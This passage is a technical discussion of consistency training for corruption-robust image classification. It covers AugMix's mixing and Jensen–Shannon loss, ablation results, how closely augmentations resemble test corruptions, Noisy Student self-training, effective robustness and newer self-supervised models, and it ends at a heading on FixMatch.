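Applying many operations in a row produces varied images, but the result soon stops looking like a photograph of anything. AugMix gets its variety by averaging several short chains of operations:

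1. Build three chains, each with one, two or three randomly chosen operations, and apply each chain to the original image $x$. Operations with adjustable strength get a random strength every time.
2. Draw three weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters set to 1, which makes every possible set of weights equally likely. Use them to average the three results pixel by pixel.
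3. Draw a number $m$ from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and use it to blend the average with the original.

The altered copy is therefore

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m$ is 0.4, the original image makes up 40% of the copy, and the outputs of the three chains make up 30%, 18% and 12%. On average, the original makes up half of a copy. AugMix makes two such copies of each image, with new random choices for each copy.

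### The Jensen–Shannon loss

The network predicts class probabilities for the original image and for both copies. The training loss adds the ordinary classification loss on the original to a penalty for disagreement among the three predictions:

$$-\log p_{\text{orig}}(y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2)$$

To compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, average the three predictions and measure how far each one is from the average:

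$$M=\tfrac13(p_{\text{orig}}+p_1+p_2),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big)$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original, (0.7, 0.3) for one copy and (0.5, 0.5) for the other. The average $M$ is (0.7, 0.3), and the three divergences are

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]&=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.3}\approx0.116\\ \mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]&=0\\ \mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]&=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.3}\approx0.087\end{aligned}$$

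The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a third of their sum, or about 0.068. AugMix multiplies it by $\lambda = 12$, so the penalty is about 0.81. If the first class is the correct one, the network has classified the original correctly, and the classification loss is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11. Nearly 90% of the loss for this image then comes from disagreement between the predictions.

Suppose a class is drawn at random from one of the three predictions. The divergence measures how much, on average, seeing that class helps identify which prediction it came from. If the predictions are identical, it doesn't help, and the penalty is zero. The divergence between three predictions can't exceed $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, so one badly damaged copy can't dominate a training step. Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with only one copy worked less well and that adding a third helped only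 marginally.

AugMix lets all three predictions move toward one another, whereas UDA holds the prediction on the original image fixed. The label on the original keeps AugMix's predictions from converging on the same wrong answer, so AugMix doesn't need UDA's confidence mask or sharpening.

### How much the loss contributes

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the same network, a Wide ResNet, with different parts of AugMix switched on. The table gives average error on the corrupted test sets. "Random chain" means applying one random chain of operations to each image, without mixing.

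| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random chain and loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains and loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

AugMix lowers error on CIFAR-10-C by 15.7 points. The augmentation alone lowers it by 13.8 points, and adding the consistency loss lowers it by another 1.9, or 12% of the total. On CIFAR-100-C, the loss accounts for 3.9 of 17.4 points, or 22%. Without mixing, the loss lowers CIFAR-10-C error by 2.3 points. With or without mixing, it removes about a seventh of the errors that the augmentation leaves on CIFAR-10-C.

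Even these modest figures don't reflect the loss alone. With the loss, the network processes three versions of each image instead of one, and the labels apply directly only to the original. Without it, the network learns from the altered copies through their labels. The comparison is therefore between two training schemes, and the one with the loss uses considerably more computation per pass through the data.

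Variety seems to matter more than careful tuning on CIFAR-10-C, where random chains had 17.0% error and AutoAugment's tuned combinations, without the overlapping operations, had 23.9%. But on ImageNet-C the tuned version had a lower mCE than a random version (72.7% against 76.1%), so conclusions about augmentation from CIFAR don't always hold for larger images.

The loss contributed a larger share in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Tack, Yu and colleagues started with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by the small change that most increases its loss. They then added AutoAugment, and finally a Jensen–Shannon loss between attacked versions of two augmented copies of each image. Average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 24.0% to 23.4% with the augmentation and to 22.1% with the loss. Both effects were small, but the loss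 contributed about twice as much. Augmentation may have helped less because adversarial training had already made the network less sensitive to many changes.

AugMix's loss may add nothing when augmentation is very strong. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a mixture of real and computer-generated images, some of them restyled to look like paintings, and also applied TrivialAugment, a simple random augmentation scheme. Adding AugMix's loss raised accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C but lowered it by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 points on the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, a smaller set of 200 classes. The team had tuned the rest of the training without the loss, which may have put the loss at a disadvantage. Still, the result fits the idea that augmentation and the loss both make a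 network less sensitive to irrelevant changes, so the loss adds less when the labeled copies already cover many such changes.

The loss also slows training. Siedel and colleagues found that NoisyMix, a successor to AugMix that uses the same loss, took 2.1 times as long per pass as standard training on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 times as long on Tiny ImageNet.

### Vision transformers

All the networks in the AugMix experiments were convolutional, so they detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine information from all of them. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images, so it usually needs more data or stronger augmentation.

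Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, tested whether a vision transformer benefits more from a consistency loss than a ResNet does. They trained a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar size on ImageNet, using several augmentations with and without AugMix's loss. For the transformer, the loss raised clean accuracy with every augmentation and raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by close to 5 points in many cases. For ResNet-50, it helped with some augmentations and hurt with others, on both clean and corrupted images.

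This is the strongest evidence that the loss can matter a great deal, but extra computation may again explain part of the improvement. All the models made 100 passes through the data, but those trained with the loss processed about three times as many images in each pass. The transformer was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, as is normal when it is trained from scratch on ImageNet alone, so it may have had more to gain from any extra training. A comparison with equal computation would show how much of the 5 points comes from the loss itself.

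Pretraining can matter more than the augmentation or the loss. Siedel and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained it briefly on Tiny ImageNet. Without special augmentation, it reached 54.6% accuracy on the corrupted images, compared with 24.7% for a convolutional network trained from scratch. Their full augmentation raised this to 62.0% for the transformer and slightly improved its clean accuracy, from 87.9% to 88.5%. Tiny ImageNet's images come from ImageNet, so the pretraining matched the task unusually closely.

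### Clean accuracy under AugMix and its rivals

Across four network designs, AugMix more than halved error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and slightly reduced error on clean ones. The table gives the averages that Hendrycks and colleagues report.

| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% |

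Adversarial training more than triples the clean error for a small gain on corrupted images. Cutout has the lowest clean error but does slightly worse than standard training on corrupted images, so neither measure predicts the other. AugMix's average does not show that clean error rose slightly, from 6.1% to 6.5%, for the All Convolutional Network, the simplest of the four designs.

On ImageNet, the main comparison is with Stylized ImageNet, which adds training images repainted in other styles. Every network in the table is a ResNet-50.

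| Training | Clean ImageNet error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6% |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2% | 73.3% |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 25.2% | 64.9% |

AugMix lowers both clean error and mean corruption error (mCE). Training on Stylized ImageNet also lowers mCE but adds 3.3 points of clean error. Combining the two methods gives the lowest mCE, with a clean error between those of the two methods used separately. Compared with AugMix alone, the combination lowers mCE by 3.5 points and raises clean error by 2.8. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier will receive corrupted images. AugMix can also be combined with other kinds of methods, including test-time adaptation.

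The size of AugMix's benefit on ImageNet is less certain than the table suggests. The table's standard network has an mCE of 80.6%, while the ResNet-50 in the original benchmark had the same clean error and an mCE of 76.7%. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also reports an mCE of 76.7% for a plain ResNet-50, and 72.8% with AugMix, while clean accuracy rose from 75.7% to 76.2%. AugMix therefore lowered mCE by 3.9 points, compared with 12.2 in the original AugMix experiments. Differences in training probably explain much of this gap. Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix for 180 passes through the data, longer than is usual for ResNet-50, which may also have lowered its clean error. In both comparisons, AugMix helped on corrupted images without hurting clean accuracy.

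### When robustness costs clean accuracy

Clean accuracy can fall when an augmentation changes what the image shows. Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, give the example of handwritten digits, where a large rotation turns a 9 into a 6. Hendrycks and colleagues show that swapping an image's colours can similarly make one bird species look like another. Consistency training then penalises the network for making different predictions for the original and altered images. The classification loss penalises it for confusing the classes, and the network's predictions may end up less confident on ordinary 6s and 9s.

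Too much mixing may cause the same trouble. Mixup blends two different training images and their labels. Applying AugMix on top of it raised error even on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, from 11.2% to 13.3%, possibly because some of the blends looked like a different class.

Matymov and colleagues built a method that learns augmentation strength during training, and applied it to a pretrained ResNet-50. Learning AugMix's strength instead of fixing it raised clean ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 75.3% and lowered average error on ImageNet-C from 61.5% to 60.7%. Since both measures improved, the fixed strength can't have been the best available trade-off. But the differences are small, and with Mixup the method lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points and hardly changed error on corrupted images.

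Clean accuracy can also fall when an augmentation keeps the label correct but removes a useful cue. Textures such as fur, feathers and bark help identify what is in a clean photograph. Stylized ImageNet replaces them with unrelated textures, so the network has to rely more on shape. This helps when a corruption damages texture, but the network loses information that is reliable in clean images. The results for individual corruptions only partly fit this explanation. Adding Stylized ImageNet to AugMix cut the corruption error for snow from 75% to 66% and for pixelation from 69% to 60%, but raised it for zoom blur from 66% to 72%.

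Removing texture from only some of the training images, or only partly, seems to avoid lowering accuracy on clean images. Siedel and colleagues repainted a share of the real CIFAR-100 training images and drew new styles throughout training. Clean accuracy rose from 77.4% to 78.9%, and accuracy on corrupted images from 48.8% to 62.3%. The best share for corrupted images was generally higher than the best share for clean ones, so a trade-off appeared only above the lower of the two. Umakantha and colleagues instead blended each image roughly half and half with a repainted copy. Combined with the consistency loss, this gave their vision transformer its best accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

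Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images more, and more persistently. Some fine patterns that help to classify clean images are small enough for an adversarial change to erase or imitate, so the network probably learns to ignore them. In Tack and colleagues' experiments, a consistency loss recovered a little of the lost accuracy. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.6% with plain adversarial training, 85.4% with AutoAugment added and 86.5% with their loss as well. A more ordinary consistency loss, which compares the augmented copies without attacking them, raised clean accuracy to 88.0% but lowered accuracy under attack from 55.2% to 53.1%. Even 88.0% is well below the roughly 95% that ordinary networks reach on CIFAR-10.

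Training with a consistency loss can also worsen predictions on clean medical images. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, trained networks to detect breast cancer in mammograms and tested them on images with raised contrast. AugMix had a better Brier score than standard training on these images but a worse one on unaltered mammograms. The Brier score penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence. AugMix's training here also included high-contrast images, so the experiment provides little evidence about unseen corruptions. But it shows that AugMix's good results on clean photographs may not extend to images where fine differences in brightness could carry diagnostic information.

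### Similarity between augmentations and test corruptions

Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlap with the test corruptions and used none that add noise or blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that removing identical operations isn't enough, because the remaining ones can still produce images that look much like the corrupted test images.

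For example, shifting an image sideways doesn't blur it, but averaging several shifted copies produces something like motion blur. They trained networks with one type of operation at a time, overlaying altered copies as AugMix does. Operations that move pixels greatly improved accuracy on motion blur, while colour operations didn't help.

To test the idea more widely, Mintun and colleagues measured how close an augmentation scheme comes to a corruption. They took a network trained on ordinary images and used its last hidden layer to represent each image as a list of numbers, $\hat f(x)$. A transformation $t$ is then represented by the average change it makes to that list:

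$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The distance from a scheme to a corruption $c$ is the distance from the corruption's average representation to the nearest of many transformations $a$ sampled from the scheme:

$$d=\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

They used the nearest sample because a network needs only a few relevant examples. In one test, they trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of impulse noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero.

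Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on all 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance went with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The link was weak for the other three, which were brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. Including solarizing brought a scheme much closer to impulse noise, since both put unexpectedly bright pixels into an image, and including sideways shifts brought it much closer to motion blur. Both operations were among those left after Hendrycks and colleagues removed the ones that overlapped with the corruptions.

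AugMix's own results on ImageNet-C show some of the same pattern. Corruption error fell most for contrast, from 79% to 58%, and motion blur, from 84% to 66%. AugMix excludes the "contrast" operation, but it keeps two others that stretch or equalize the range of brightness in an image. But corruption error for Gaussian noise also fell, from 79% to 65%, although none of AugMix's operations adds such noise.

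### Tests on dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains part of AugMix's success, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and, for each dataset, used their representation to select the 10 least like the standard ones. They made the new sets as hard as the old ones for an ordinarily trained network, and fixed the selection method before seeing how any augmentation performed. The new corruptions include checkerboards, ripples, sparkles and several unusual kinds of noise.

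Every augmentation scheme did worse on the new corruption sets. AugMix's error rose from 11.1% to 16.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.2% to 52.4% on ImageNet, while the error of ordinary networks barely changed (27.0% to 27.1% and 58.1% to 57.7%). Robust networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation didn't consistently do worse either, so the new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general.

Two later studies also tested AugMix on both kinds of corruption. The table shows how many points AugMix gained over ordinary training on each kind. The figures from Yang and colleagues are reductions in mCE, and the rest are changes in plain accuracy or error.

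| Experiment | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mintun and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| Mintun and colleagues, ImageNet | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Siedel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| Siedel and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Siedel and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, ImageNet | 3.9 | 4.6 |

In the CIFAR experiments and in Mintun and colleagues' ImageNet test, AugMix kept 60 to 80% of its gain on the dissimilar corruptions. It kept only about a quarter on Tiny ImageNet, while in the 2026 comparison its gain was slightly larger on the dissimilar corruptions than on the standard ones. So the objection is right that scores on the standard sets often overstate AugMix's general robustness, but most of the benefit usually remains. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to patches of the training images, kept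 much less of its gain, which fell from 8.8 points to 1.1 on ImageNet.

AugMix's benefit also varies widely across the ten corruptions being averaged. On ImageNet, it reduced error on blue noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, but had slightly higher error than ordinary training on two other new corruptions, plasma noise and brown noise. Blue noise resembles the impulse noise in the standard set, and Mintun and colleagues suggest that their distance measure may not have captured this similarity. Without blue noise and checkerboards, AugMix's average advantage over ordinary training shrinks to 3.1 points.

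How much this matters depends on what the classifier is for. Motion blur, unlike plasma noise, is common in real photographs, so an augmentation that resembles motion blur is useful even if it works only because of that resemblance. But excluding operations identical to the test corruptions isn't enough to make the benchmark a good predictor of performance on corruptions that nobody anticipated. The benchmark's four extra corruptions for tuning don't solve the problem, because they also resemble the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test.

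None of these experiments separates the effect of the consistency loss from that of the augmentation on corruptions unlike those used in training. The loss may generalise better to such corruptions because it directly penalises changes in the prediction. But it acts only on the augmented copies, so its benefit may also be limited to corruptions that resemble them.

Checking all three measures can change the assessment of a method. Yang and colleagues' method finds the internal features of a network that change least when images are corrupted, and trains the network to rely on varied versions of those features. Adding it to AugMix lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1%, a larger improvement than AugMix alone made in their tests. But clean accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.9%, and mCE on the dissimilar corruptions rose slightly, from 74.8% to 75.4%.

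## Noisy Student and training on 300 million unlabeled images

AugMix used only ImageNet's 1.3 million labeled images. Noisy Student, which Xie and three colleagues at Google developed shortly after UDA, added about 300 million unlabeled images and used a much larger network. Its best mCE was 28.3%, compared with 68.4% for AugMix on ResNet-50. Consistency training is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

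### A separate teacher

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* describes a loop of four steps:

1. Train a teacher network on the labeled images.
2. Run the finished teacher on clean unlabeled images and keep its predictions as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a student network, at least as large as the teacher, on the labeled and pseudo-labeled images together, adding noise to the images and to the student itself.
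4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

If $\theta_t$ and $\theta_s$ are the weights of the teacher and the student, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the student minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\,f^{\text{noised}}_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(\tilde x_j),\,f^{\text{noised}}_{\theta_s}(\tilde x_j)\big)$$

where the first sum covers the $n$ labeled images and the second the $m$ unlabeled ones.

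The second sum is a consistency loss much like UDA's, since the prediction on a clean image becomes the target for an altered copy. UDA's target comes from the network being trained and shifts with every update, while Noisy Student's comes from a network that has finished training and stays fixed until the next round.

The team chose a separate teacher because methods that rely on a model's own early predictions worked less well in preliminary experiments on ImageNet. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the 1,000 classes. If the target gives every class 0.1%, the consistency loss is lowest when the prediction on the altered copy does the same, so the loss hinders the network from learning to distinguish classes. UDA's mask and sharpening are meant to prevent this, but they add settings that take a lot of compute to tune on large networks. A teacher trained on all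 the labels provides useful targets from the student's first training step.

The published results for ResNet-50 don't show a clear advantage for the separate teacher. UDA reached 79.05% clean accuracy with every ImageNet label and 1.3 million extra images, while Noisy Student reached 78.9% with a far larger collection. The two experiments also differed in other ways, and the teacher may matter more for bigger networks.

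### Data, noise and compute

The team selected its unlabeled images from a pool of 300 million in JFT, an internal Google collection whose labels it ignored. It removed copies of ImageNet's validation images and classified the rest with EfficientNet-B0, a small network trained on ImageNet. It then kept images whose top class had a probability above 0.3, up to the 130,000 with the highest probabilities in each class, and duplicated images in classes that had fewer. This gave 130 million training images, of which 81 million were distinct.

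The filter mainly removes pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It probably also removes some badly degraded photographs, as UDA's filter may have done. But 0.3 is a low threshold, and 81 million photographs are likely to include many that are blurred, dark or heavily compressed. The student may therefore have learned from natural versions of some test corruptions.

The student trains with three kinds of noise. RandAugment applies two strong random operations to each image, dropout switches off a random half of the units in the final layer, and stochastic depth skips whole layers at random. The teacher produces pseudo-labels without this noise, so it behaves like an average over many partly disabled networks. The student learns to match that stronger average while some of its own units and layers are switched off.

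The largest network, EfficientNet-L2, has 480 million parameters. Training it once took six days on 2,048 Google TPU cores, or about 295,000 core-hours, and the best model required three such rounds. An EfficientNet-B7 with 85.0% accuracy was the teacher for the first L2 student, which reached 87.6%. The second student reached 88.1%, and the third, trained with twice as many unlabeled images for each labeled one, reached 88.4%.

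### Results on clean and corrupted images

The team compared this model with an EfficientNet-L2 trained on labeled images only. The baseline also used RandAugment, so strong augmentation of the labeled images can't explain the difference. Besides ImageNet-C, the table includes ImageNet-P, in which each image goes through a series of small changes. The flip rate measures how often the model's top prediction changes over that series, relative to AlexNet's rate.

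| Measure | Labeled images only | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C, 224 pixels | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C, 299 pixels | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| mCE, 224 pixels | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| mCE, 299 pixels | 42.5% | 28.3% |
| Flip rate, 224 pixels | 27.2% | 14.2% |
| Flip rate, 299 pixels | 23.7% | 12.2% |

Noisy Student reduced errors by a fifth on clean images and by more than a third on corrupted images at 224 pixels. Adversarial training and training on Stylized ImageNet, by contrast, lowered clean accuracy.

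Raising the resolution from 224 to 299 pixels also lowered the baseline's mCE by 5 points with no change in training. The paper's headline result, a drop in mCE from 45.7% to 28.3%, compares an older model tested at 224 pixels with Noisy Student at 299. With both at 224 pixels, Noisy Student's mCE is 30.0%. That is still a large improvement, given that the older model was trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images labeled with hashtags.

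### Noise, data and model size

The team tested the role of noise on a mid-sized network, EfficientNet-B5, by removing noise from the unlabeled images while keeping it on the labeled ones. The table gives clean accuracy for two amounts of unlabeled data.

| Training | 1.3 million unlabeled | 130 million unlabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy Student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
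| Without augmentation | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Without any noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| With noise in the teacher too | 83.7% | 84.4% |

With 130 million images, the method raises clean accuracy by 1.1 points, 0.8 of which disappear without noise. Augmentation, which trains the student to be consistent across altered images, accounts for 0.5 points, just under half of the gain. With the smaller collection, the whole gain disappears without noise. That makes sense, because without noise, a student the same size as its teacher can match the pseudo-labels perfectly by copying it. However, the smaller experiment used only mild augmentation, so the two experiments differ in more than the amount of data.

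More unlabeled data helped, but with diminishing returns. EfficientNet-B4 had 83.2% accuracy without unlabeled images, 83.9% with about 8 million and 84.0% with all 130 million. The largest network, L2, benefited more from extra training on unlabeled images. With an L2 teacher that had 87.0% accuracy, an L2 student scored 86.7% when trained on equal numbers of labeled and unlabeled images, and 87.4% when trained on three unlabeled images for each labeled one.

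The form of the pseudo-labels also matters when the unlabeled images are unlike ImageNet. When the teacher had little confidence in its prediction for an image, training the student on only the teacher's top class could lower accuracy, while training on the full set of probabilities did not. The teacher would often have little confidence on a badly corrupted photograph.

The team attributes 0.5 points of the final improvement in clean accuracy to the larger network and 2.9 to Noisy Student, but the two effects aren't independent. With labels only, moving from B7 to L2 raised accuracy from 85.0% to 85.5%. After repeated rounds of Noisy Student, B7 reached 86.9% and L2 reached 88.4%, a difference of 1.5 points. Some of that difference comes from L2's larger share of unlabeled images, but the larger network also seems to need the extra data to benefit much from its size.

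All these experiments measure clean accuracy, not mCE, so they can't show how much of the fall in mCE from 47.5% to 30.0% comes from the noise, the images or the repeated rounds. A student trained on the same 130 million images without augmentation, then tested on ImageNet-C, would have been the most useful comparison for judging the consistency constraint.

### Effective robustness

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* describes the gain in accuracy as having "an outsized impact on robustness". At 224 pixels, accuracy rose by 13.9 points on corrupted images and only 2.9 on clean ones. But more accurate models usually do better on corrupted images even without being trained for robustness.

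Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects. They take ordinary ImageNet models and fit a curve, $\beta$, that predicts accuracy on a harder test from accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

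Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the harder one. They also define relative robustness, the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ from adding a method to a model. Noisy Student's relative robustness on ImageNet-C is the 13.9 points above. A useful method should score above zero on both measures, because a model can beat its predicted accuracy by getting much worse on the standard test.

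Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the relationship between the two accuracies is often close to a straight line once both are on a suitable scale. Changing the network, the length of training or the number of training images moved models along the line, not off it. A simplified model suggests why. Suppose that two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and that a shift multiplies the distance between their centres by $\alpha$ and the width of the clouds by $\gamma$. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of the shift,

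$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.5, a classifier with 97.7% clean accuracy scores 84.1% after the shift, and one with 99.87% scores 93.3%. About 2 points on the clean test become about 9 on the shifted one, without any special robustness. An outsized gain in points can therefore be exactly what the trend predicts.

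The trend holds better for some corruptions than others. On CIFAR-10-C, clean accuracy explained 99% of the variation between models in fog but only 44% under Gaussian noise. In the simplified model, the trend breaks down when a shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Noise of equal strength in every pixel has this effect on real images. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as CIFAR-10's images, the share of variation explained rose from 44% to 93%. Corruptions followed the trend more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

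### Two readings of Noisy Student's gain

Taori and colleagues list no corruption accuracy for Noisy Student, but their results for smaller EfficientNets allow a rough estimate. EfficientNet-B0 had 76.5% accuracy on clean images and 43.8% on corrupted ones, while B5 had 83.1% and 60.3%. On the log-odds scale, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, accuracy on corrupted images rose about 1.6 times as fast as clean accuracy. Raising clean accuracy from 85.5% to 88.4% adds 0.26 to its log-odds, so the log-odds for corrupted images should rise by about 0.41. That would take EfficientNet-L2 from 62.6% to about 72% on corrupted images at 224 pixels, and from 66.6% to about 75% at 299. Noisy Student reached 76.5% and 77.8%.

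By this estimate, higher clean accuracy accounts for two thirds to three quarters of the gain, leaving 3 to 5 points of extra robustness. The split is uncertain because Taori and colleagues averaged over a wider set of corruptions, and the calculation extends the trend beyond the models it came from. The ImageNet-C scores also come from a version of the network without its final fine-tuning at high resolution, so 88.4% may not be that version's exact clean accuracy.

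Other self-trained models support the view that robustness mostly follows clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that Facebook researchers had trained with pseudo-labels on a large unlabeled collection. It scored 79.2% on clean images and 50.2% on corrupted ones, where an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 41.6%. But an ordinary ResNeXt-101 with 79.3% clean accuracy scored 49.7% on the corrupted images. Miller and colleagues likewise found that a self-trained CIFAR-10 model fell exactly on the trend line for a newly collected test set. They suggest that filtering the unlabeled images with a CIFAR-10 classifier may have removed variety that could have made the model more robust. Noisy Student's filter could have the same drawback.

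Some of the evidence for a separate robustness effect comes from video. Taori and colleagues used two tests that count a model as correct only if it is right on every one of a group of similar neighbouring frames. Noisy Student beat its predicted accuracy by 2.4 points on one test and 7.4 on the other, but by only 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, a fresh set of ordinary photographs. No other model trained on extra data combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on the video tests. The larger gains on video fit a consistency effect, since those tests directly measure whether small changes alter the prediction. The halved flip rate on ImageNet-P also fits, though higher accuracy probably explains part of it.

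Augmentation can also raise corruption robustness without much change in clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that EfficientNet-B7 scored 84.7% on clean images and 69.1% on corrupted ones with RandAugment, compared with 84.3% and 62.8% with AutoAugment. So applying RandAugment to 81 million more images could plausibly have made Noisy Student somewhat more robust by itself.

Both effects are probably real, and clean accuracy is probably the larger one. The 13.9-point improvement is useful to someone choosing a classifier for foggy images, whatever its cause. But the cause matters for judging consistency training, because another method that raised clean accuracy to 88.4% would probably have brought much of the same benefit.

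### Self-supervised models in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers adapted Noisy Student at test time and tried the method on hospital and satellite images. Others removed labels from the main stage of training. The best-known example is Meta's DINO family, whose models learn to match a network's outputs for different views of the same image.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a recent version. Each training image yields two large crops and eight small ones. A teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's as in Mean Teacher, processes the large crops. The student processes all ten and learns to match its output for each crop to the teacher's outputs for the others. For a second loss, some patches of the large crops are hidden from the student, which learns to predict the teacher's outputs for them. The outputs are scores for thousands of learned, unnamed categories. A balancing step spreads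 the teacher's targets across those categories, so the network can't minimize the loss by giving every image the same output.

Researchers use labels only at the end, when they freeze the network and train a single linear layer on ImageNet. The table compares Noisy Student with models tested this way. PEcore and SigLIP 2 learned from images paired with text, while the other four newer models learned from images alone.

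| Model | Input size in pixels | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 299 for mCE | 88.4% | 28.3% |
| DINOv2 | 448 | 87.3% | 24.1% |
| DINOv3 | 512 | 88.4% | 19.6% |
| Web-DINO | 448 | 85.9% | 31.2% |
| Franca | 448 | 84.8% | 40.0% |
| PEcore | 448 | 89.3% | 22.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 512 | 89.1% | 30.0% |

DINOv3 has the same clean accuracy as Noisy Student but an mCE almost 9 points lower, so clean accuracy can't explain the difference. DINOv3's higher input resolution may explain some of it, since Noisy Student's mCE fell by 1.7 points when the resolution rose from 224 to 299 pixels. The procedures also differ, because DINOv3 uses a frozen network with a linear layer.

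Clean accuracy also predicts robustness poorly among the newer models, which were all tested the same way. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its mCE is more than 10 points higher. This weakens the view that robustness simply follows clean accuracy, at least for models pretrained on different data.

Matching views at a large scale doesn't guarantee a low mCE either. Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3 and belongs to the same family of methods, yet its mCE is higher than Noisy Student's. Data selection may be part of the reason. The DINOv3 team started with 17 billion Instagram images and selected 1.7 billion to cover visual concepts evenly. It added images similar to those in standard research collections, and used ImageNet images, without their labels, for a tenth of the training steps. In shorter training runs, training on this mixture gave 87.2% clean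 accuracy, compared with 84.8% for unselected images. The team didn't report mCE for those runs.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures consistency in DINOv2 and CLIP directly, by comparing a network's internal representations of an image and an altered copy. It reports that DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabeled images. DINOv3's main collection is about twelve times as large, and its network has six times as many parameters, so we can't attribute its lower mCE to better consistency training alone.

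## Corrupted images in the unlabeled training set

The unlabeled images in the experiments so far were mostly clean photographs. A carmaker that collected footage from its cars would get many frames with fog, rain or motion blur, while its much smaller labeled set might be mostly clear. Training on the footage could help because it includes the conditions in which the network will be used. But consistency training takes its targets from the network's own predictions, which are least reliable on the corrupted frames.

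### How FixMatch works

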